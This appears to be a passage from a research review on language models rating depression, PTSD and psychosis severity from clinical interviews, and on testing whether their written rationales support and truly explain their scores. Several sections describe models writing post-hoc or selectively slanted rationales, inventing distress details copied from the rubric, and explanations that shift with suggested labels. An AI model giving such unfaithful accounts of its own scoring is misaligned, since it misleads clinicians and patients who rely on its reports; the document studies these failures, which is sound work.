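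Lin compared summed item scores with directly predicted totals on the PHQ-8. The two methods ranked people equally well, each with a median AUC of 0.78, but summing produced higher totals in 8 of the 11 models, and switching methods changed a median of 24% of screening decisions. For PTSD, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* that direct totals did better than sums of four subscales.

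When a questionnaire's total is defined as a sum, it makes sense for code to add the item scores and look up the severity category, mainly because a reader can then check the result. The evidence doesn't show that this is always more accurate than having the model give the total directly, and a team that switches from direct totals should recheck its cut-off.

### A scale with no items to add

Some scales consist of a single overall judgement, so they have no item scores to add up. The Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale (CGI-S) runs from 1, "not at all ill", to 7, for patients who are among the most extremely ill. Li and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 77 notes about patients with major depression, using a version of the scale written for depression. GPT-4o rated the same notes with the same rubric.

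Weighted kappa was 0.85 between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists' average rating, and 0.77 to 0.78 between pairs of psychiatrists. These figures don't show that GPT-4o did better than a psychiatrist, because an average of three ratings contains less noise than any one of them and is easier to agree with. GPT-4o's kappa with individual psychiatrists ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and on whether the prompt included examples. Llama 4's kappa with the average rating was lower than GPT-4o's, at 0.70.

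GPT-4o's rating differed from the average on 31 notes. It was too high on 22 and too low on 9, and only one rating was off by two points or more. The researchers rounded fractional averages up, which if anything would hide some of the over-rating.

In the mismatched notes, GPT-4o tended to score too high if a note stressed one or two examination findings, mentioned anxiety or came from an inpatient ward. It tended to score too low if the examination was unremarkable and the symptoms appeared only in brief phrases. A reader could have seen from item scores whether anxiety had raised a particular score, but a single overall rating doesn't show this unless the rationale mentions it.

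Agreement was also lower for short notes, with a kappa of 0.72 for notes of fewer than 1,007 words and 0.92 for the rest. Short notes probably leave out details that a rater needs, although other differences between short and long notes could also explain the gap.

The study measured how well GPT-4o and three psychiatrists agreed when interpreting patient notes. None of the psychiatrists examined the patients for the study, so an inaccurate note would have misled them and GPT-4o in the same way.

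### One point on the sleep item

Code can add up item scores correctly and still give a doubtful severity category. In the invented PHQ-8 record from earlier, the participant said, "I'm up until three most nights", and the model scored the sleep item 2. The eight items add up to 9, which is "mild" and below the screening cut-off of 10.

"Most nights" means at least eight nights out of fourteen. By Dhingra and colleagues' day counts, 7 to 11 days score 2 and 12 to 14 days score 3. If the participant meant nine nights, the model's score of 2 was right. If they meant twelve, the sleep item should be a 3, which raises the total from 9 to 10 and changes the result to "moderate" depression and a positive screen. The quotation is real and relevant in both cases, and a model could write a reasonable rationale for either score.

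Two other items have the same problem. The participant reported being "down more days than not" and worn out on "most days", and the model scored both items 2. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 2 and a 40% probability to a score of 3 for each of mood, sleep and energy, and the scores for the other five items are certain. There are then two sensible ways to calculate the total.

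1. Take the most likely score for each item. The three uncertain items each get a 2, the others add 3, and the total is 9.
2. Take the expected value of each item, which is its average score weighted by probability. For the uncertain items this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The total is 3 + 3 × 2.4 = 10.2.

The first method gives a rating of "mild" and the second gives a positive screen. If the three items are independent, the chance that all of them are really 2s is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. So the total is probably 10 or more even though 2 is the most likely score for every uncertain item, and a record with only one number per item can't show this.

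Most people are not that close to the cut-off. When Lin switched between these two methods, a median of only 4% of screening decisions changed. A consistent tendency to choose the higher score has a larger effect. In the middle of the range Lin studied, each extra point of average over-rating on the PHQ-8 total added about 13 positive screens per 100 people.

### One set of interviews, 880 raters

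Lin's study shows how much a PHQ-8 result can depend on the choice of rater. Lin built 880 raters by combining 11 open models, two versions of each transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation), and 40 methods of asking for and reading the score. Thirty of the methods summed eight item scores, and ten used a direct total. Lin applied every rater to the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews and compared the results with the participants' own questionnaires, on which 57 people (30.2%) had screened positive.

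To find out where the differences in scores came from, Lin analysed 330 of the raters that summed their items.

| Source of the differences in total scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Particular combinations of model and answer format | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Particular combinations of participant and model | 8.1% |
| Wording of the request | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
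| Everything else | 22.0% |

The 30.0% for the model means some models scored everyone higher than other models did. The 10.5% for the participant means some people got higher scores than others from all kinds of raters. The choice of model therefore accounted for almost three times as much variation as stable differences between people. Counting every component that involves the participant raises the participant's share to 31% and leaves 69% for the rater alone.

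These shares depend on which raters are included. Lin deliberately used a wide range of models, from about one billion to 21 billion parameters, and some of the answer formats were odd. A set of similar, carefully chosen models would probably differ less. But even when Lin kept only the raters that answered in digits, the model still mattered 2.4 times as much as the participant.

The differences between raters led to different screening decisions. One participant had a questionnaire total of 5, well below the cut-off, yet half of the 880 raters screened them as positive. No participant got the same decision from every rater. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two randomly chosen raters disagreed on an average of 40% of participants, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

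Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. However, Lin used the participants' questionnaires to pick these raters, and a clinic can't do that without collecting its own questionnaires. Among 44 raters that Lin chose only for their sensible settings, disagreement was 31%.

People with questionnaire totals of 4 or less accounted for almost half of the disagreement, because some raters scored nearly everyone too high. So the disagreement wasn't limited to people near the cut-off, such as the participant in the sleep example.

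### How many people are flagged, and which ones

Two raters can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they flag different people. Lin separates these with a simple formula:

`disagreement = difference in the shares flagged + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement`

The "smaller one-sided disagreement" is the share of people flagged only by the stricter rater. In the earlier AUC example, Qwen2.5 7B would flag 24 of 100 people and Mistral 7B would flag 80, so they must disagree about at least 56. If Mistral flags everyone Qwen flags, they disagree about exactly 56. If Mistral leaves out three of Qwen's 24, the disagreement rises to 56 + 2 × 3 = 62.

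About 38 percentage points of the 40% disagreement among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 came from differences in how many people they flagged. In most cases, the lenient raters flagged everyone the strict raters did and many more.

The raters differ in whom they score as most depressed, not only in where they draw the line. Lin tested this by having each rater select the 57 people it scored highest. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 that used expected values still disagreed about 18% of participants. If a clinic had 57 appointments to offer, changing the rater would replace about 17 of the people selected.

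Seemingly minor choices changed the results too. The table shows the median share of participants whose screening decision changed when Lin altered only one setting.

| What changed | At the cut-off of 10 | When selecting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Digits replaced by letters | 13% | 15% |
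| Request to answer as the participant would | 8% | 11% |
| Request to use tone and other indirect cues | 8% | 11% |
| Request in a psychiatrist's voice | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the letters changed about as many decisions as rating unmentioned symptoms as absent, though only the latter changes the scoring rule and should affect the results. Reversing the letters also changed which people a rater ranked highest. Even running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions. A clinic that updates its software may therefore need to test its rater again, even if the model's name and the prompt stay the same.

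The scores also seem to pick up things other than depression. Among people below the cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms screened positive more often than their PHQ-8 totals would predict. Across the whole sample, people who talked more also screened positive more often than predicted. Depression and PTSD often occur together, and these correlations don't show what the models were responding to. They are still a reason to check whether the evidence given with a score is about the item.

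### Adjusting the cut-off with 40 questionnaires

If a rater scores everyone too high, a clinic can raise its cut-off. Lin tested this in four steps.

1. Pick 40 participants at random and look at their questionnaires.
2. Keep the raters that reach an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40 people.
3. Give each rater a new cut-off, so that it flags about as many of the 40 as screened positive on the questionnaire.
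4. Apply the new cut-offs to everyone else.

For example, if 12 of the 40 people screened positive and a rater's twelfth-highest score was 14, its cut-off would rise from 10 to 14. Lin repeated the procedure with 200 random splits and tried other ways of adjusting the scores.

| Method | Correct decisions | Median sensitivity | Disagreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cut-off of 10 | 61% | 83% | 40% |
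| Match the number of positive screens | 75% | 56% | 20% |
| Keep at least 80% of known positives | 68% | 78% | 27% |
| Fit a straight line from score to PHQ-8 total | 75% | 42% | 16% |

Matching the number of positive screens halved the disagreement and raised accuracy, but the typical rater missed 44% of the people who screened positive, up from 17%. The 75% accuracy is also only about 5 percentage points higher than a rater would get by flagging nobody. A service that wants to avoid missing people would probably prefer the third row, despite its lower accuracy and additional false alarms.

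About one person in five still got a different decision from a different rater after the adjustment. Moving a cut-off changes how many people a rater flags, but not how the rater ranks them.

Moving the cut-off also leaves the item scores unchanged. Suppose a clinic raises its cut-off to 14 and a patient's total is 12. The patient now screens negative, but the record still contains eight rationales for item scores that add up to 12, which is in the "moderate" range on the PHQ-8. The clinic has decided that the rater scores too high without finding out which items are wrong. The record would be clearer if it showed the original total, the new cut-off and the adjusted decision separately.

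### The second set of interviews

Lin fixed the main analysis in advance and then ran it once on the 86 interviews that E-DAIC adds to DAIC-WOZ. The automatic transcripts of those interviews leave out the questions asked by Ellie, the virtual interviewer, so Lin could use only 440 of the 880 raters.

The results were very similar. The choice of model accounted for 26.2% of the differences in scores and the participant for 13.0%. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of participants. New cut-offs based on 40 questionnaires raised the share of correct decisions from 59% to 75% and lowered the disagreement to 21%.

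Adjustments based on the first set of interviews didn't always work on the second. When Lin subtracted each rater's average over-rating in the first set, the median share of people flagged in the second fell from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had screened positive. Cut-offs set to match the number of positive screens came closer, flagging 37%.

The replication makes it unlikely that the main results were an accident of one group of participants. It is weaker evidence that they would hold at other clinics, because both sets of results come from the same laboratory and the same kind of interview. Lin added the adjusted cut-offs and the equal-numbers test after seeing the second set of results, so the findings from these analyses are more tentative than the main ones.

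### Raters that write rationales

The language models Lin used as raters didn't write rationales. For each item, the software started the model's reply with "Answer:" and read the probability of each permitted answer, so the models couldn't reason in writing first. Lin left the reasoning section empty even for the model designed to use one. The 40% disagreement is therefore not an estimate for systems that quote evidence and explain each score.

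Writing a rationale before scoring could make raters agree more, because it lets a model find the relevant passage and compare it with the anchors. It may not help much when the evidence fits two scores, as in the sleep example, because one model can justify a 2 and another a 3. Kebe and colleagues' tests also showed that reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy.

Kim and colleagues' three models did write rationales, and the shares they flagged varied much less than in Lin's study. GPT-4o scored 19.8% of the items as significant, Gemini 21.3% and Claude 22.0%, compared with 18.9% for the psychiatrists. In Lin's study, the typical share of people flagged ranged from 14% for one model to 99% for another. But Kim and colleagues also used larger models, a single prompt and interviews that asked about the symptoms directly, and they counted items instead of people. Any of these could explain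 the narrower range.

To isolate the effect of the rationale, researchers would have to run the same models on the same interviews with and without one, and repeat this with several wordings. Until someone does, a clinic can't assume a rater's cut-off is right because its explanations are good. The clinic can compare the rater's results with questionnaires from a few dozen of its own patients, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the software.

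## Whether the written rationale supports the number

A model can describe a patient correctly and still give the wrong score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MLlm-DR*, report that a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, noted that a participant slept eight hours and still gave a 2 for sleep problems. Anyone who knows the scale would notice that error. A score that is one point too high is much harder to catch when the rationale describes a real sleep problem.

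Researchers have tested rationales by checking their claims, rescoring patients from the rationale alone, grading the writing, and asking experts whether they agree. None of these tests fully establishes whether the evidence supports a score of 2 rather than 1 or 3.

### Checking each claim

Kaliosis and colleagues studied 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. They recorded an average of seven and a half minutes of spoken answers from each participant to questions about their lives, and the participants filled in a 17-item version of the PTSD Checklist. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, so totals range from 17 to 85.

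The researchers checked the rationales that Llama 3.1 70B had written for 50 transcripts. GPT-5 split these rationales into 359 separate claims. Three trained graduate students compared every claim with the transcript and answered three questions about it.

| Question | Majority answer | At least one annotator objected | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's words support the claim? | Yes for 95.3% | 9.2% | 0.424 |
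| Is the model's inference correct? | Yes for 88.6% | 18.9% | 0.575 |
| Is the severity too low, too high or about right? | Dropped from the analysis | Dropped from the analysis | 0.038 |

The third alpha is close to 0, the level expected by chance, so the researchers dropped that question. They call the exercise an analysis of faithfulness, but it compares the claims with the interview and doesn't test what produced the score.

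The first two results are good, but small error rates add up over a whole rationale. Each rationale had about seven claims, so if the incorrect inferences were spread randomly across the claims, about 58% of rationales would contain at least one.

The third question matters most to someone auditing a number. Suppose a responder says that he jumps at loud noises and no longer takes the subway, and a model writes that he startles easily and avoids reminders of the attacks. Both claims are true, but they don't show how severe his symptoms are. They would be just as true whether the model gave a total of 35 or 55, which fall on opposite sides of 44, a common cut-off for PTSD on this scale.

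GPT-5 was also instructed to leave out final scores and any statement assigning one. The students therefore never checked whether the symptoms justified the number, so the 95.3% doesn't measure the share of scores that had support.

That step may have had little basis in any case. The example in GPT-5's instructions suggests that these rationales led to a single total, and the study's prompt for single totals describes only the two ends of the scale, where 17 means minimal symptoms and 85 means extreme ones. Neither the model nor a reader can tell from the prompt what separates a 35 from a 55.

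People may be able to judge severity from a transcript despite the near-chance result. In the same study, two clinical psychology students gave totals for 187 whole transcripts, and their ICC was 0.96. They had first practised on 70 interviews, seeing the participant's true total after each one, and discussed their disagreements after every 50 transcripts. The annotators had a more unusual task, judging the severity rating against one claim at a time.

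Alpha can also be low when nearly all the answers are the same. On the first question, pairs of annotators agreed 94.8% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.424. The 0.038 may be low partly for this reason, so the question is worth asking again about whole rationales, with annotators who have practised on the scale.

### A more accurate total with fewer reasons

Kaliosis and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a total. In one, the model scored four groups of symptoms (re-experiencing the trauma, avoidance, low mood and numbness, and being constantly on edge) and gave reasons for each score, and the researchers combined the four scores. In the other, the model gave the total directly. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B without worked examples. Each cell gives the correlation with the participants' own totals, then the average error in points.

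| What the prompt added | Four subscales | Direct total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.407, 13.9 | 0.443, 11.0 |
| A request for evidence from the transcript | 0.412, 13.4 | 0.467, 10.4 |
| Definitions of the subscales | 0.426, 11.0 | 0.463, 10.0 |
| The usual spread of scores | 0.407, 9.6 | 0.452, 7.8 |

The direct total was more accurate than the summed subscale scores in all four rows. One possible reason is that the model's subscale scores correlated less with one another than the participants' did (0.53 on average, compared with 0.71), so adding them up may have added noise. The less accurate method is easier to audit, however, because a reader can compare each of the four scores with the reasons given for it, whereas a single total has to be accepted or rejected whole.

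Asking for evidence improved accuracy slightly. The largest gain came from telling the model that most people score between 17 and 30 and that totals above 50 are rare, which cut the error of the direct total from 11.0 to 7.8 points. Because that information is about other people, no quotation from the patient can support the part of the score that depends on it, and a rationale made up only of quotations would omit it.

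The researchers also tried rescaling the models' totals to match the average and spread of the real totals. This lowered the error for most models, but it changed the number after the model had written its reasons. As with an adjusted cut-off, the record should also keep the original number.

### Scoring the patient again from the summary

A more direct test is to give someone the rationale without the score and ask what score they would assign. Zhu and colleagues did this with psychosis-risk interviews. They tested 11 open models, with between 1 billion and 80 billion parameters, on 678 transcripts from 373 people. Each transcript covered the first half hour of a PSYCHS interview.

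For each symptom, the model returned `severity` and `frequency` scores from 0 to 6 and a `summary` of three to five sentences. The summary had to quote or paraphrase the minimum evidence for the scores and mention any uncertainty.

Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall, had an ICC of 0.74 with the researchers' scores for severity and 0.75 for frequency. Agreement on severity ranged from 0.86 for hearing things that aren't there to 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, such as a false belief that someone is secretly in love with you. The model's scores tended to be too high when the researchers' scores were below 4. When Zhu and colleagues used the model's scores to decide who met the criteria for high risk, they correctly identified 93% of those who did but also flagged 42% of those who didn't.

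Two of the study's authors, both experienced with these interviews, then scored a tenth of Llama's summaries without seeing the scores given by the model or the researchers.

| Scores compared | Severity correlation | Frequency correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reading the summary, and the model | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Experts reading the summary, and the researchers | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| The model, and the researchers | 0.82 | 0.80 |

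This is the best evidence so far that a model's rationale can support its score, because the experts had to work out a score from the text themselves. The table also shows that experts who read only the model's summaries came closer to the researchers' scores than the model did. The differences are small, but they suggest that some summaries contained enough information for a better score than the model gave.

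Scores can correlate at 0.87 and still be off by a point. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, the experts' scores would typically differ from the best straight-line prediction by about one point, the distance between neighbouring scores. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap between the model's scores and the experts', so the average difference would have been useful to know for a model that tends to over-rate.

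A slanted summary would also pass the test. Suppose a student says that people stare at him on the bus, then adds that his headphones are very loud. The model gives suspiciousness a 4 and writes, "Reports that strangers stare at him on public transport." An expert who reads only that sentence might well give a 4 too, and the two scores would agree. Both would be too high because the summary left out the headphones.

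A model can mislead a reader by selecting evidence, without inventing any. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) tested rationales written by language models for and against possible answers to everyday questions. Rationales for an answer led both people and other models to judge it more plausible, and rationales against it led them to judge it less plausible. Zhu and colleagues' schema puts the summary after the scores, so the model could select evidence that fits the scores it has already given.

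Comparing the summaries with the transcripts catches some of these problems. The experts judged that 93.3% of summaries fully represented the transcript, but 2.7% (roughly 13 of about 470) contained invented details that affected the score. Most of these details were statements that an experience was distressing or disrupted daily life. The patients hadn't reported this, but the scoring guidance mentions it, and the model had apparently copied it from there.

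Details borrowed from the rubric make the re-scoring test easier to pass, because an expert who reads a summary that repeats the rubric's language will tend to arrive at the model's score. Under the PSYCHS rules, distress can decide between two scores when the other judgements conflict, so one invented sentence about distress may change the score. Re-scoring from a summary is therefore informative only if someone also checks the summary against the interview.

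Zhu and colleagues also reviewed the 15 cases where the models' scores were furthest from the researchers'. In eight, the models had treated a fairly ordinary experience as a symptom, for example by scoring someone as suspicious because they were worried about being bullied. In four, talk about a different symptom had raised the score. In two, the reviewers thought the transcript supported the model's score.

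A reader needs the rubric as well as the evidence to check a score. In the bullying case, the quotation can be genuine and the summary accurate, but the score is still too high because mistrust of people who really are hostile isn't a symptom of psychosis.

### Grading the quality of the rationale

Kim and colleagues used three models to score interviews with Korean cancer patients and three newer models to grade the rationales. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1 each graded every rationale from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and the researchers averaged the three grades. They tested whether the grades were related to the size of the scoring error.

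| Dimension | What a high grade means | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Higher grades went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Points to specific evidence | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 | Larger errors for GPT-4o and Claude |
| Structure | Sets out evidence, interpretation and score | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Larger errors |
| Mapping | The score follows from the interpretation and the rules | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Smaller errors |
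| Expansion | Goes beyond what the transcript contains | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Larger errors |

GPT-4o's explanations had the lowest grades for citation, structure and mapping, but its scores were the closest to the psychiatrists'. A clinic that chose a model for its well-organised explanations and many quotations would have picked Claude, which over-rated more than GPT-4o.

Mapping comes closest to score support, and better mapping went with smaller errors. But mapping covers only the last step. If a model misreads one bad night as a week of insomnia and gives a 2, the score still follows from the mistaken reading. Claim checking would catch the misreading, so the two tests work better together than alone.

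Better citation and structure most likely go with larger errors because some cases are harder than others. More than half of the psychiatrists' scores were 0. When a patient plainly has no hallucinations, the model has little to quote, needs only a short rationale, and will almost always score the item correctly. A patient who hints at hopelessness gives the model more to quote and interpret, and more chances to be wrong. Kim and colleagues make this point about expansion, and it could apply equally to citation and structure.

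The analysis allowed for patients and items that were hard to score in general, but it couldn't fully allow for a particular item being hard to score in a particular patient. All three models scored the same items for the same patients, so researchers could make a better comparison by checking whether the model with the better rationale on a given item for a given patient also had the smaller error.

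The four grades are probably correlated as well. The analysis seems to have included them together, so the result for structure comes from comparing rationales with equally good mapping. Among those, extra structure may reflect little more than length.

Kim and colleagues checked the reliability of the model graders against psychiatrists in a subset of 10 patients. The ICC between the models' average grades and the psychiatrists' grades ranged from 0.646 to 0.822, with only moderate agreement on citation and structure. When they repeated the analysis with the psychiatrists' grades, all four relationships pointed in the same direction, but not all were statistically significant, and 10 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

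Averaging three graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and the EviDial results on correlated judges make that doubtful. The graders also came from the same three companies as the models they graded. The researchers removed the models' names, but a grader might still score a familiar style higher.

Model graders have done worse on a closely related question in law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked language models whether rationales for predicted court outcomes were sufficient and supported the result. Most of the models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The test used 30 documents, and the uncertainty was so large that even this agreement may not be reliable.

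### Asking experts whether they agree

Experts can also read a rationale and say whether they accept it. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to score depression items and write rationales from the participant's words, voice and facial movements. Three assessors with mental-health backgrounds reviewed 100 test samples from E-DAIC and CMDC, a Chinese interview dataset.

| Assessors' verdict | CMDC | E-DAIC |
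|---|---|---|
| Fully agree | 77% | 64% |
| Reasonable | 14% | 19% |
| Disagree | 9% | 17% |
| Model's score matched the assessors' rating | 87% | 73% |

On E-DAIC, the assessors found 83% of the rationales at least reasonable, but their ratings matched the model's in only 73% of cases. If both figures cover the same samples, the assessors accepted at least 10% of the rationales even though they rated the participant differently from the model.

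Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the assessors rated the participants before they saw the model's output. If they saw the output first, the 73% may be too high, because a plausible score with a fluent explanation is easy to accept.

How the model learned to write rationales is a further reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training examples with each participant's true score in the prompt, so it was explaining scores it had already been given. It wrote about 1,300 explanations for E-DAIC, one per item for each participant in the training set. By Xu and colleagues' strict standard, only about 2% of symptoms in E-DAIC have enough evidence even to tell whether the symptom is present. Most of the training examples therefore probably gave confident reasons for scores that couldn't be determined from the interview, and the smaller model learned to write the same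 way.

The number may not come from the same part of the system as the rationale. A separate component predicts a score from the model's internal state, and the system can use this score when the written answer doesn't contain one.

In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected accounts of a happy memory and a distressing one from 3,699 people, and trained models to predict each person's PHQ-9 total from them. One version also wrote an explanation after the total and listed the phrases that had influenced its prediction. Training the model to write explanations made almost no difference to accuracy, with an AUC of 0.786 compared with 0.789 without them.

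Two psychiatrists then reviewed 16 predictions in which the model was highly confident but contradicted the participant's questionnaire. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they split on the other four. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model sometimes reflects clinical reality better than self-report does.

That could be true, because people with little awareness of their own mood may fill in a questionnaire inaccurately, and a psychiatrist may notice this in the way they talk. But both psychiatrists co-wrote the study, and the paper doesn't report that anyone hid the model's answers from them. In their comments, they discuss the model's judgement and the phrases it chose, so they had seen its output by then.

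The comments also show that an expert can approve a label that the evidence doesn't support. In at least four of the 12 cases, the reviewers called the model's judgement appropriate while noting that the person's current mood was unclear or that there was too little evidence. In one of these, they accepted "depressed" because of adversity in childhood. Childhood adversity raises the risk of depression, but the PHQ-9 measures symptoms over the last two weeks.

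A clinician can also agree with the model's label but disagree with its score. In one of the split cases, a psychiatrist agreed that the participant was depressed but considered the depression mild, while the model had rated it severe.

All 16 cases were ones where the model and the questionnaire disagreed, which makes the result harder to interpret. The study also included no deliberately wrong predictions, so there is no way to know how often these psychiatrists would have approved whatever they were shown.

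### Hiding or changing the score

A better test would control what reviewers know about the score. Suppose a participant says, "I couldn't get to sleep on about five nights this past fortnight," and the model gives the sleep item a 1, the correct score under the PHQ-8 day counts. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to three groups.

| Group | What reviewers see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
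| Hidden score | The interview evidence and the rubric | Give their own score |
| Real score | The same, with the rationale and a 1 | Accept or reject the score |
| Altered score | The same, with the rationale and a 2 | Accept or reject the score |

If reviewers accept 90% of the real scores and 30% of the altered ones, they can tell which number the evidence supports. If they accept 90% and 80%, their approval means very little. With 200 records in each group, the 95% interval for that difference would be about 3 to 17 percentage points, assuming independent judgements.

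The hidden-score group helps explain a small difference. If most of its members independently choose a 1, the evidence is clear, and the reviewers who accepted a 2 were deferring to the score they were shown. If their scores are split between 1 and 2, the evidence doesn't determine which score is right.

Reviewers could spot some altered scores without looking at the interview, for example when the rationale includes "several days" but the score beside it is a 2. Researchers should therefore include a harder version, in which a model rewrites the rationale to argue for the altered score. Reviewers who check the evidence should still reject that score.

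No published study seems to have run this full comparison on clinical rationales. Zhu and colleagues hid the scores, but their experts scored the model's summary instead of the interview. Kaliosis and colleagues showed the annotators the predicted total beside each claim.

The closest precedent comes from school examinations. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners mark copies of the same 200 scripts. Half still carried the first examiner's marks and comments, and the other half had them removed. Removing them considerably changed how closely the new marks agreed with the old ones and with each other. Because Murphy removed the marks and comments together, the experiment can't show which of them influenced the examiners. A test of clinical rationales would need to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the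 reasons.

Most research on rationales in automated essay grading has not tested whether they support the score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) measures how similar the models' rationales are to the human raters' in wording and meaning, but similar rationales can accompany different scores. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) uses GPT-4o to compare 1,000 pairs of rationales for accuracy and relevance, but does not test whether either rationale would fit a neighbouring score equally well.

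Researchers have more often used altered scores to see what a model writes when given a score. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health research papers that experts had already scored from 1 to 4, with each of the four scores as a suggestion for each paper. The models were far from simply copying the suggestion. Their final score matched it in 31.89% of cases, while a model that gave a paper the same score regardless of the suggestion would match it in 25%.

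The suggested score could still change the model's written reasons. Preiss and Yang looked at cases where a model had scored a paper too low and then reviewed the same paper again after receiving the experts' score. The review became clearly more positive when the model raised its score to match, and changed much less when the score stayed too low.

When a model that had scored too generously lowered its score to match the experts', its review still contained few of their criticisms. Average coverage of those criticisms was 0.24, where 1 means that the review covered a criticism fully. The model had reached the experts' score largely without their reasons, which comparing scores alone would not have shown. Another language model measured the coverage, so the exact figure is uncertain.

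Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a similar test for models that compare two summaries of a document. The model sees the summaries with no labels, with true labels saying which one a language model wrote, with the labels swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. The researchers then take the cases where swapping the labels didn't change the verdict and measure how far the explanation moved:

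`explanation shift = (1 − similarity of the two explanations) / 2`

A shift of 0 means the two explanations are the same. Any consistent shift towards the false label shows that the explanation depends on something other than the summaries. Tapwal and colleagues found substantial shifts of this kind, but they were much smaller when the model had to write notes with quotations, which it could not edit afterwards, and then score from the notes alone.

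The same design would suit clinical scoring. A team could have the model score the same interview several times, telling it each time that an earlier rater had given the sleep item a different score (1, 2 or 3). If the model writes a fluent rationale for all three scores, its rationale is poor evidence for any of them.

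## Whether the rationale shows what produced the score

A rationale can support its score and still be unfaithful if something else produced the score. Suppose a participant talks flatly about losing her job and mentions that she wakes at four most mornings. A model might infer moderate depression overall, give every item a 2, and then find a quotation to go with each one. Her remark about waking at four would support the 2 for sleep, but the model would have given that item a 2 even if she had slept well.

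Lin's results suggest that a model could score all the symptoms from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. The eight item scores from a typical rater moved together closely, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.91. Across raters, this consistency had almost no relation to accuracy. Real symptoms of depression also tend to occur together, so a high alpha by itself is weak evidence that a model scored them from one impression.

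### What the order of writing rules out

Because a model writes one field after another, their order limits what the rationale can have done.

If a model writes the score before the rationale, the written rationale can't have caused the score. *BoRP* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, includes a prompt with this problem. The model is supposed to formulate a rationale and then base a score on it, but the required output puts the score first. Unless the model reasons somewhere else before producing this output, it has no written rationale to base the score on.

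A rationale written after the score may still be accurate, because whatever led the model to write a 2 could also shape the explanation. Human annotators also worked in this order in the suicide-risk data that *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) examines, choosing a risk level for each post and then marking the words that supported it. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to explain why some people had scored high and others low. The paper describes the answers as post-hoc explanations, not direct evidence of how the model made its ratings.

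If the rationale comes first, it can influence the score because it becomes part of the model's input. But the model may already be leaning towards a 2 and choose quotations that support it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of reasoning models and found that the models often settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

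A rationale can affect the result even when its content is ignored. In *Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model considers five themes in an interview, such as family and work. For each theme, it rates how strongly the interview points to depression, to good health or to neither, and writes a rationale for each rating. Software then weights the ratings by how confidently the model wrote the rationales, calculated from the token probabilities. Leaving out these weights lowered accuracy on DAIC-WOZ from 85.1% to 72.3%, so the rationales contribute to the diagnosis. However, the calculation doesn't consider what the rationales mean, and a reader can't tell from the text how confident the model was.

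Reasoning models may determine the score in the text they generate before answering, often called thinking tokens. The rationale in the record can therefore come after the score was determined, even if its field precedes the score field. The thinking text is a better place to look for what produced the score, but companies don't always show it, and it may also leave out factors that affected the score.

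### Changing the input to find the cause

To find out what a score depends on, a researcher has to change something and see whether the score changes. The simplest test deletes the quoted lines. For a symptom the model scored as present, the test has four steps.

1. Score the original interview and save the lines that the record quotes.
2. Delete those lines and score the item again with the same model, prompt and settings.
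3. Go back to the original, delete the same amount of unrelated text and score that version.
4. Repeat every run enough times to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

If the quoted lines mattered, deleting them should lower the score more than deleting unrelated text does.

Another test keeps only the quoted lines and removes everything else. If the score stays the same, those lines are enough to produce it.

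Researchers can also insert a statement that contradicts an earlier one. For example, the participant who wakes at four might add, "Actually, that was last year, I sleep right through these days." The sleep score should then fall to 0. The inserted statement needs to make clear which claim is current, because otherwise the interview has no clear correct score.

When the rationale comes before the score, a researcher can stop the model between the two and edit the rationale, for example by changing "wakes early most mornings" to "woke early once". If the model then gives a lower score, it is using the text of its rationale. If the score stays the same, the rationale may have had no effect, or the model may have relied on the transcript, which contradicts the edit.

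The last test adds a cue that should make no difference, such as a line at the top of the transcript that reads "Batch 7: severe cases". If the sleep score rises from 1 to 3 and the rationale discusses only sleep, the rationale omits something that affected the score. If the score doesn't change, the test provides no information about the rationale.

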